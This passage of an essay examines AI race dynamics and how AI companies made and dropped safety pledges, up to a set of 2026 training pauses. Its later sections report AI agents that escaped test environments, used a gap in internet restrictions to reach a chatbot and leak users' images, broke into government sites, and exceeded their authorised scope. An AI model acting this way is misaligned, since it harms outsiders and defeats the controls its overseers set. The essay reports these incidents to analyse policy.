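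Players often chose the unsafe step even when the maximum risk was 90 per cent. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, they were no more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. When the researchers then looked for other patterns, they found that the rival's last move was the best predictor. In their fullest analyses, players whose rival had just taken an unsafe step had 80 to 90 per cent higher odds of taking one themselves.

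Falling behind also seemed to matter, but despite the paper's title the evidence for this is weaker, since race position had a statistically significant effect in only one of the two fullest analyses. The experiment shows that people copy a rival's recklessness, but a setback affected only the player who had taken the risk, so it doesn't show how people would act if a mistake could ruin everyone.

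### Arguments that racing is a mistake

A developer can accept these models and still decide that racing is foolish, because the result depends on the numbers used. In the worked example, if hurrying alone won the race only 60 per cent of the time instead of 80, it would be worth 0.42, less than the 0.45 from mutual care. Both developers would then do better to be careful, even if they feared each other's victory as much as a disaster.

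In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that the United States would be wrong to race China to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because it might lose the race, provoke a war or lose control of the AI. They also answer Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would leave time to get safety right. His plan requires the United States to reach superintelligence without China attacking first, and then to make China accept its terms or disarm it. The American government must also want to use its lead for safety. It could, since those in the lead sometimes pause in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but they pause because they fear the disaster enough.

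A country convinced of the danger couldn't end the race by itself. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They estimate that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up. They propose banning the largest AI training runs and tracking the specialised chips these require, so that governments could check on one another, but admit that the political will for this doesn't yet exist.

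Other proposals would make losing less frightening. In Tan's model, neither developer would gain by deploying first if the loser received half the prize. Rendall and colleagues suggest that countries share what they learn about keeping AI under control, since no country benefits if a rival loses control of its system. During the Cold War, the United States similarly gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A country could share such information even during a race.

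### Races against imagined rivals

These models assume that a rival exists, but real developers often have to guess whether they have one. The Manhattan Project's scientists overestimated Germany's bomb project, and many Soviet biologists believed they were competing with an American weapons programme that had already ended. People also underestimate their rivals, as General Groves did with the Soviet bomb project.

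In the worked example, a developer with no rival gets 0.9 by being careful and 0.7 by hurrying. Suppose the developer is unsure whether a rival is hurrying, and considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster. Hurrying is then the better choice only if the developer thinks the chance of a hurrying rival is above about 54 per cent. A developer that considered a rival's win worse than a disaster would hurry at a lower probability.

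Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see less secrecy and less control of technology than in the nuclear arms race, and little in China's public statements or behaviour to suggest that it is trying to build superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States have created and promoted almost all of the story of such a race. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which would benefit from policies meant to beat China.

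This is a good reason to distrust confident claims about Chinese intentions, but it doesn't show that China isn't racing. A government could keep such a project quiet, and its public statements would be poor evidence either way. Even if China isn't racing now, it may feel forced to start if American officials act as though it is. American AI companies also compete with one another, whatever China is doing.

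## AI companies founded on worry about AI, 2014 to February 2026

Several of the companies competing to build the most capable AI exist because their founders were afraid of it. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the London laboratory DeepMind, said in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 and reportedly agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the deal. Fear of what Google might do with DeepMind helped lead to the founding of a rival, OpenAI, within two years.

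### Altman, Musk and the fear of Google

In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. That May he emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop its development. Altman thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that if AI was coming anyway, someone other than Google should build it first. He suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection drawn mostly from the two men's later court case.

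Frisch and Peierls had reasoned similarly about Germany. Altman also wanted safeguards, and later proposed that OpenAI's board be required to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. But he planned to start the laboratory before publishing a letter about regulation.

OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a non-profit. It competed with DeepMind for researchers from the start, and raised its founding team's salaries by $100,000 the day after the launch. Two months later Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. DeepMind really was ahead of OpenAI, unlike the German bomb project, which was behind the American one.

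In January 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted warned Musk that OpenAI's plan to publish its work might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything helped recruitment in the meantime. When OpenAI withheld the technical details of GPT-4 in 2023, it cited both safety and competition, so its secrecy is poor evidence that concern about danger restrained it.

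The founders also came to fear one another. In a 2017 email listed by Tech Emails, Sutskever and his colleague Greg Brockman agreed with Musk that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, could create "an AGI dictatorship", but objected that Musk's plan for OpenAI could make Musk a dictator too. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018.

### The charter of 2018

In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI was concerned that the late stages of AGI development could become a race with no time for precautions, so it said it would stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within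 two years.

In the race models' terms, OpenAI was claiming it would value a careful rival's win almost as much as its own. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival was careful enough, and it promised to step aside only near the end of the race. Until then, the charter said, OpenAI had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence.

OpenAI never invoked its promise to step aside. In its view, no rival had met the conditions, so making the promise had not required it to give anything up. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in 2023, still cited the promise and a cap on investors' returns as protection against racing. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in 2025, and Euronews (2026) reported in April 2026 that the company's new principles no longer included the promise.

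Gioino (2026) points out in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission. This is weaker evidence that the company had changed its views, because the charter's one-sentence version of the mission hadn't contained the word either.

### Why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI

Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI and helped create its early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. He and several colleagues left around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. He has since said that his group believed models would keep improving with more computing power, and that they needed safety work as well as scale. He also said that it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to build your own. Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge* attributes the split to OpenAI taking Microsoft's money and closing off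 its technology, but Amodei has denied that the Microsoft deal was the reason. His account should be treated with some caution because he gave it years later, as the head of a competitor.

In March 2023, Anthropic gave its reasons for building powerful models. It argued that some dangers appear only in very capable systems, so safety researchers need such systems to study. It also hoped that a careful company could set standards that others would copy.

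Altman in 2015 and Amodei in 2021 made versions of the same argument, that if they didn't build powerful AI, someone less careful would. The argument assumes that powerful AI will arrive whether or not they build it, that they would handle it better than whoever took their place, and that one more competitor doesn't bring the danger much closer. Critics mostly attack the last assumption.

*Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic's founders had already sped up the field by scaling up GPT-2 and GPT-3. Google had published the underlying design in 2017, and somebody else would probably have scaled it up eventually, but that could have taken years. Every founder can believe that his own company is the careful one, as in Tan's model of the race.

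The critic Zvi Mowshowitz takes a position between the two in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), where he accepts that a company can be the best available option and still fall short of what the situation requires.

### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI's first well-known act of restraint was to withhold the full version of GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text convincingly, when it announced the model in February 2019. The full version had 1.5 billion *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so at first it published only a much smaller version. It released larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

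Some researchers called this a publicity stunt, and the claim of danger did bring GPT-2 a lot of attention. OpenAI had no product to sell at the time, so it lost little by waiting. But its stated reason is believable, because it gave the reason in advance and kept to a staged plan. The delay was effectively cut short in August, when two recent Brown University graduates released their own copy, made with about $50,000 worth of computing. A model of this kind therefore became available about six months later than it might have, and it turned out to be fairly harmless.

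In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers and sold access to it. This let the company block abusive customers but also brought in money, so it's hard to say how much safety concerns influenced the decision.

### Google's withheld chatbots

By 2020, Google engineers had built a chatbot called Meena, which became LaMDA, and two of them wanted to release it to the public. According to The Wall Street Journal, executives refused, saying in at least one instance that the program didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. The two engineers left in 2021 and started their own chatbot company.

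Fear of harm to the public was only part of the reason. A chatbot that invented facts would have damaged Google's reputation, and one that answered questions directly might have taken customers from its search advertising. In December 2022 executives told staff that Google had to be more careful than a small start-up because people trusted its answers.

Anthropic also had a chatbot, Claude, ready. By Amodei's account, the company decided in the summer of 2022 not to release it because of the risks. In March 2023, Anthropic said publicly that it had kept Claude for safety research and was now deploying it because the gap with other companies' public models had narrowed. It gave this explanation within a year of the decision, but after chatbots were widely known to be popular.

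Anthropic's restraint may not even have slowed its nearest rival. In November 2023 The Atlantic reported that OpenAI had hurried to release ChatGPT in autumn 2022 partly because of rumours that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If so, Anthropic's work on a chatbot sped up a release that the company was trying not to provoke. This is some of the best evidence for the objection that new entrants make everyone else hurry.

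OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google's management declared a "code red". The company announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google dance. Google had probably kept chatbots from the public for a year or two, but it stopped doing so within months of a rival's success.

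### The two letters of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Musk. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not.

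No major laboratory announced a pause. Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail, and that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. OpenAI was doing part of what the letter asked, but only because it hadn't planned to start training GPT-5 yet. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter appeared, and xAI released its first chatbot that November.

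The second letter was a single sentence, published on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had just left Google to speak freely. The statement is excellent evidence that leading developers were aware of the danger, but it didn't call for a halt to any work.

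In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superhuman AI. The team broke up in May 2024, when both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, complained that safety had come second to products, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised computing power. Anthropic and Google released new models within seven months of signing. Bengio moved his own research towards safety, and Hinton left his job. The academics therefore changed course more than the chief executives did.

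### How safety frameworks were meant to work

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first *safety framework*, a set of rules for which safeguards a company requires at each level of capability. Under this framework, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would need stronger defences against misuse and theft if a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. The original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind.

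A condition written in advance should be harder to explain away once a company has a finished model and a close rival. Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped the policy would push its staff to build safeguards, encourage other companies to copy it, and create agreement about when governments should act. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

The people who promoted these policies disagreed about whether to expect a pause. In 2023 the safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that the policies made a pause more likely if safeguards weren't ready in time, but couldn't replace regulation. Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, had helped design the idea with METR, a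 group that tests AI models, and later led Anthropic's revision. METR's original 2023 proposal partly supports his recollection, since it suggested that a careful company might keep developing AI if its rivals did.

The policy did change what Anthropic built. In May 2025, when the company could no longer show that a new model posed little risk of helping novices make chemical or biological weapons, it turned on its third level of safeguards. These included *classifiers*, programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. Karnofsky believes Anthropic wouldn't have made these defences so strong without the policy. The safeguards were a small case of restraint, because Anthropic limited its product in response to a danger it had written down beforehand, though it didn't have to stop training.

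The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that on 14 May 2025, eight days before the model came out, Anthropic also stopped requiring this level of security to protect against sophisticated insiders. Its reason was that few employees could steal the model, so they added little to the risk. That may be right, but changing a rule just before it applies defeats much of the purpose of writing it in advance.

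### Exceptions for reckless rivals

In its framework of December 2023, OpenAI said it would not release a model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards. In April 2025 it added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and make sure the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

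OpenAI reasoned that its precautions protect the public less once an equally dangerous system is available. Critics thought this invited a race to the bottom, in which the least careful company sets everyone's standards. OpenAI's promises answer some of this criticism, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had kept them.

Anthropic had a similar exception earlier. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, trace how it grew.

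| Date | Company | When it might lower or drop its own requirements |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | In an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | When a rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | When a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
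| February 2026 | Anthropic | By default: it promises to delay only if it has a clear lead, or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards |

### Anthropic drops its pledge

The third version of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts the most demanding safeguards in the second category. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It admitted that this situation had not yet arisen.

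Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, in two cases. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. If all its close competitors can already make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither promise covers the most likely case, a close race in which at least one rival is careless.

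Anthropic also gave practical reasons. Its tests could neither rule out that a model was dangerous nor show convincingly that it was, so a company that stopped would struggle to persuade others to stop. Governments had moved slowly. The RAND report on protecting AI models from theft described the highest level of security as "currently not possible".

Karnofsky adds that the old policy was distorting Anthropic's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to pause, perhaps for years, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models hadn't. His admission suggests that a company can't be trusted to test its own models when the result could shut it down. Anthropic could have brought in outside testers and kept the pledge. The new policy requires outside review in some circumstances but drops the pledge.

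He also doubts that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat anyone's pause as an opportunity. He wrote that he did not believe such a policy would lead any frontier AI company to slow down significantly on its own.

Futurism was unpersuaded and asked why Anthropic should stop even trying to lead by example. It also noted that the Pentagon was then threatening the company's $200 million contract over its limits on military use. That threat probably doesn't explain the change, since Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the change for about a year. Commercial pressure in general is harder to rule out, because Anthropic would lose customers as well as influence over safety if it fell behind.

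In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says Anthropic abandoned commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous, and asks how far it broke its promises. The LessWrong edition quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, saying he had been right to call the policy empty. A reader there reasonably asked where he had said so in advance.

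Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to view it more favourably. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse. They also argue that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

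Anthropic was open about the change, and its argument about pausing alone is plausible. But it had presented the policy as a way to bind itself, and it removed the pledge before it had ever stopped the company from doing anything. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it would pause on its own.

### Amodei on whether anyone could pause

In March 2023 Anthropic wrote that if AI safety proved extremely hard, the right response might include halting AI progress while researchers worked on the problem. But in 2025 Amodei told an interviewer that stopping the technology was "just not possible". He said geopolitical adversaries would build it anyway and investors with trillions of dollars of capital opposed even small restrictions.

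In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei again argued that if one company stopped, others would build powerful AI almost as quickly, and that if all the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. He did see some room to slow down if democracies denied China advanced chips, because they could use the time they gained to be more careful. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, observes that the essay's warnings also suit Anthropic's marketing, since safety helps the company sell to businesses, but doesn't think this makes Amodei insincere.

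According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulation. They knew their industry well but also had a strong interest in believing this. Amodei, Anthropic's head, tested the claim himself that November, when the company paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

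## AI companies that delayed or paused work, April to December 2026

By early 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was promising to hold back regardless of what its rivals did. Anthropic had just dropped its pledge to pause, and OpenAI had allowed itself an exception if a competitor acted recklessly. Yet each company stopped or postponed important work several times over the rest of the year.

| Date | What stopped | What continued | How long | Trigger | Cost to the company |
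|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic kept Claude Mythos from the general public | Use by selected organisations | February to June, by Amodei's account | The model's hacking ability | Part of a lead of several months, by Amodei's estimate |
| August | OpenAI paused some training of models meant for release | Preparations to release GPT-6 Astra | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run | A model escaped from a sealed test environment | No figure |
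| August | Anthropic paused riskier training tasks and outside hacking tests | Other training | Several weeks | Similar incidents | No figure |
| September | OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models | Work on less capable models | Unclear | Further incidents | Serious, according to OpenAI, but no figure |
| September | OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | Open-ended | Poor results in internal safety tests | Sales of a new model |
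| November | Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research and existing products | At least six weeks, until January | No incident, according to Amodei | Six weeks in a close race |
| November | Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models | Existing products | Until it detects misuse better | Weak detection of misuse | No figure |

### Claude Mythos

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos but gave access only to selected organisations, because it considered the model too good at breaking into computer systems for general release. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post about Anthropic, says that an unauthorised group got access on the day of the announcement.

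In October Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He wrote this months later to defend the company, but the restriction had been public since April. If he was right about the lead, no competitor could have sold an equivalent model for much of that time, so the restriction delayed the public's access to the technology.

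In June, Anthropic asked the whole industry to slow down or temporarily pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had reportedly filed for a public offering only days before. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic offered to slow down only if every rival did the same, so the request alone did not commit it to slowing down.

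### The pauses of August

Employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter about the pace of AI development in July. The letter is evidence that some developers were worried, but signing it didn't stop any work.

Over the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside computer systems during tests. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, and had shifted resources towards safety. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) adds that the company was slowing the release of new models.

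*Path to Astra*, OpenAI's own account, says the company stopped reinforcement learning for models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is a late stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The pause was narrower than headlines suggested and lasted two weeks. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Six days later, the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model.

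On 31 August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had responded by halting outside tests of its models' hacking ability and pausing the riskier training tasks for several weeks.

Both companies stopped because something had gone wrong. A company whose software has just attacked other people's computers has ordinary reasons to switch it off, such as legal liability, whatever its leaders believe about the long-term danger of AI. OpenAI's founders had written about that danger since 2015 but had not stopped any training because of it.

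### Amodei's essay and the replies

OpenAI was also considering a longer slowdown. On 11 September, Siddiqui reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) that Altman had talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. At the time, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Slowing training could have relieved the shortage, so fear wasn't the only possible reason to want a slowdown.

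On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly an employee's access. Democratic governments and industry would then govern the pace of AI together, and the United States would seek a safety agreement with China while continuing to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and has since begun working with outside evaluators.

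In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", citing AI's benefits and his earlier worry about authoritarian states. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that AI could not be built safely.

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Google DeepMind and Musk's SpaceXAI also supported the call. President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed with it. None of the three executives was a neutral judge, because Nvidia sells the chips that a faster race requires, and Amodei and Altman ran two of the leading companies.

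Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The company had presumably finished training the model before Amodei wrote the essay, so the release doesn't show that he was insincere. But he evidently didn't think that pacing the frontier required holding back a finished product.

### OpenAI's second pause

In late September OpenAI announced a broader halt to training and testing its most capable models. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* describes the incidents that preceded it. An agent meant to be practising web searches had used a gap in its internet restrictions to reach a public chatbot, which led to a leak of users' images. Agents had also got into government websites without permission.

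OpenAI later said that this pause had seriously hurt its competitive position. Webtekno reported at the end of November that it was still unclear whether the pause had ended. A graph OpenAI published that month includes GPT-6.2 and a stronger unreleased model, but it covers only pretraining, the first and most computation-heavy stage of building a model. OpenAI may have finished pretraining both models before the pause.

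The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was closer to a precaution. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI gave up sales of the model before the public had used it. But businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI might have withheld it even if it had worried only about its customers.

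### Rivals and the White House

Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call, but Google is not known to have made a comparable pause. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google said the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an independent index of coding agents. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick saying in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

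In September, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, ETV Bharat reported. SpaceXAI had released Grok 4.6 in August. Musk supported pacing, but he isn't known to have delayed any of his own company's work. In China, Xiaomi released its MiMo-V2.6 models in September for anyone to download.

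The White House preferred to let companies regulate themselves. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and courts could not enforce it. The Associated Press reported that Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. His government had also agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which might make a later agreement easier but doesn't slow AI development.

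### METR's finding about Anthropic

Anthropic was speeding up while Amodei asked others to slow down. The evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic invited researchers from METR, which helped design the first safety frameworks, to spend 11 weeks from August to October studying the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees.

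METR found that Anthropic's models' scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain this. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI itself, mostly through models assisting human researchers.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains how uncertain the figure is. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which may not resemble most real work. Employees using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but the polls were informal, and people are poor judges of how long a task would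 have taken without help.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster. This is a reasonable safety argument for secrecy, though he acknowledged that secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead.

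METR also said in the assessment that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought that Anthropic already seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. If she is right, the company's remaining promises about when to delay a highly capable model may already apply. METR learned of three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. The last finished in September or October, at about the time of Amodei's first essay or after it.

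### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Amodei said the next generation of models required a higher standard of security and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) than Anthropic had reached. He said no incident had caused the delay, which would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company wasn't satisfied by January.

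UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes how Anthropic was using the time. It had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. It had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and begun training sensitive models on isolated computers to make their *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, harder to steal. Smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei admitted would make up for some of the lost time.

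Six weeks is a substantial delay when, by Amodei's estimate, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but it is smaller compared with METR's result. If Anthropic normally improves its models 1.9 times as fast as before, and loses six full weeks of progress in a year to the delay, it would still improve them about 1.7 times as fast as before (1.9 × 46/52). Even on that pessimistic assumption, the delay would cancel less than a quarter of the acceleration.

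Amodei also announced an experiment in slowing recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, says that Amodei sees this as a small first step towards a legal speed limit. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Work on safety would be exempt.

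The wait is meant to give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one. Researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime, so during a 14-day wait they lose only the new model's improvements. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would affect them more. Anthropic finished its three unreleased models roughly one to two months apart, so if each had counted as a significant advance, researchers under the longer wait would often have been using a model one generation behind the newest.

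The speed limit was one of five principles Amodei proposed for a federal law. The others were risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and the power to block the training or release of models above set capability levels if safeguards had not kept up. States could still pass stricter rules.

### OpenAI's proposals for common limits

OpenAI had proposed its own limits on 22 November. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers track their progress by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

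A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large sample. A lower score means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.91 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 40 per cent, and 0.69 means about 50 per cent.

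The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists what OpenAI's models could do at different scores. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in writing before answering. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw transformative abilities in mathematics and hacking. Pachocki expected more surprises between 0.68 and 0.7, but could not say what. He proposed that developers agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete safety milestone, such as a better way of monitoring AI than reading its written reasoning.

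In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out a technical problem with the measure, which is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of one in four. If the first treats the word as one token, it scores 1.39. If the second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, it scores 0.69 per token, although it predicted the word no better. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any fixed limit. Developers could correct for this by measuring prediction per character, but they would also need to use the same test data.

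In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz raises the more serious objection that the score covers only pretraining. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite nearly three years of progress between them. Most of that progress came from later stages of training, so a limit on perplexity alone would have missed it. Pachocki had already said that the limits should use other measurements too. He made a small sacrifice by publishing the scores, because they gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position.

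On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits, which would change over time, on how much smarter than people AI could become, and said that companies should demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new level of capability. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes their argument that shared standards are needed so that careful companies don't fall behind.

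The statement contains no number, date or means of enforcement. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since Pachocki had at least suggested how to measure a limit. But OpenAI had not committed to stopping at any particular point, and its executives had not described any role for government. Amodei, by contrast, asked for a law that could block his own company's models.

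### Commercial motives

Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it first sold shares to the public on 19 November. Amodei's essay appeared 11 days later. The shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock at the close of trading, so the essay may not have caused the rise, but investors didn't treat the delay as a disaster.

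According to the blog, Anthropic's warnings repeatedly coincide with product launches and financing, and nobody outside the company can check whether it delayed anything. A reader of StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and be spending the time on later stages of training. METR's list of recently finished models makes this plausible. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

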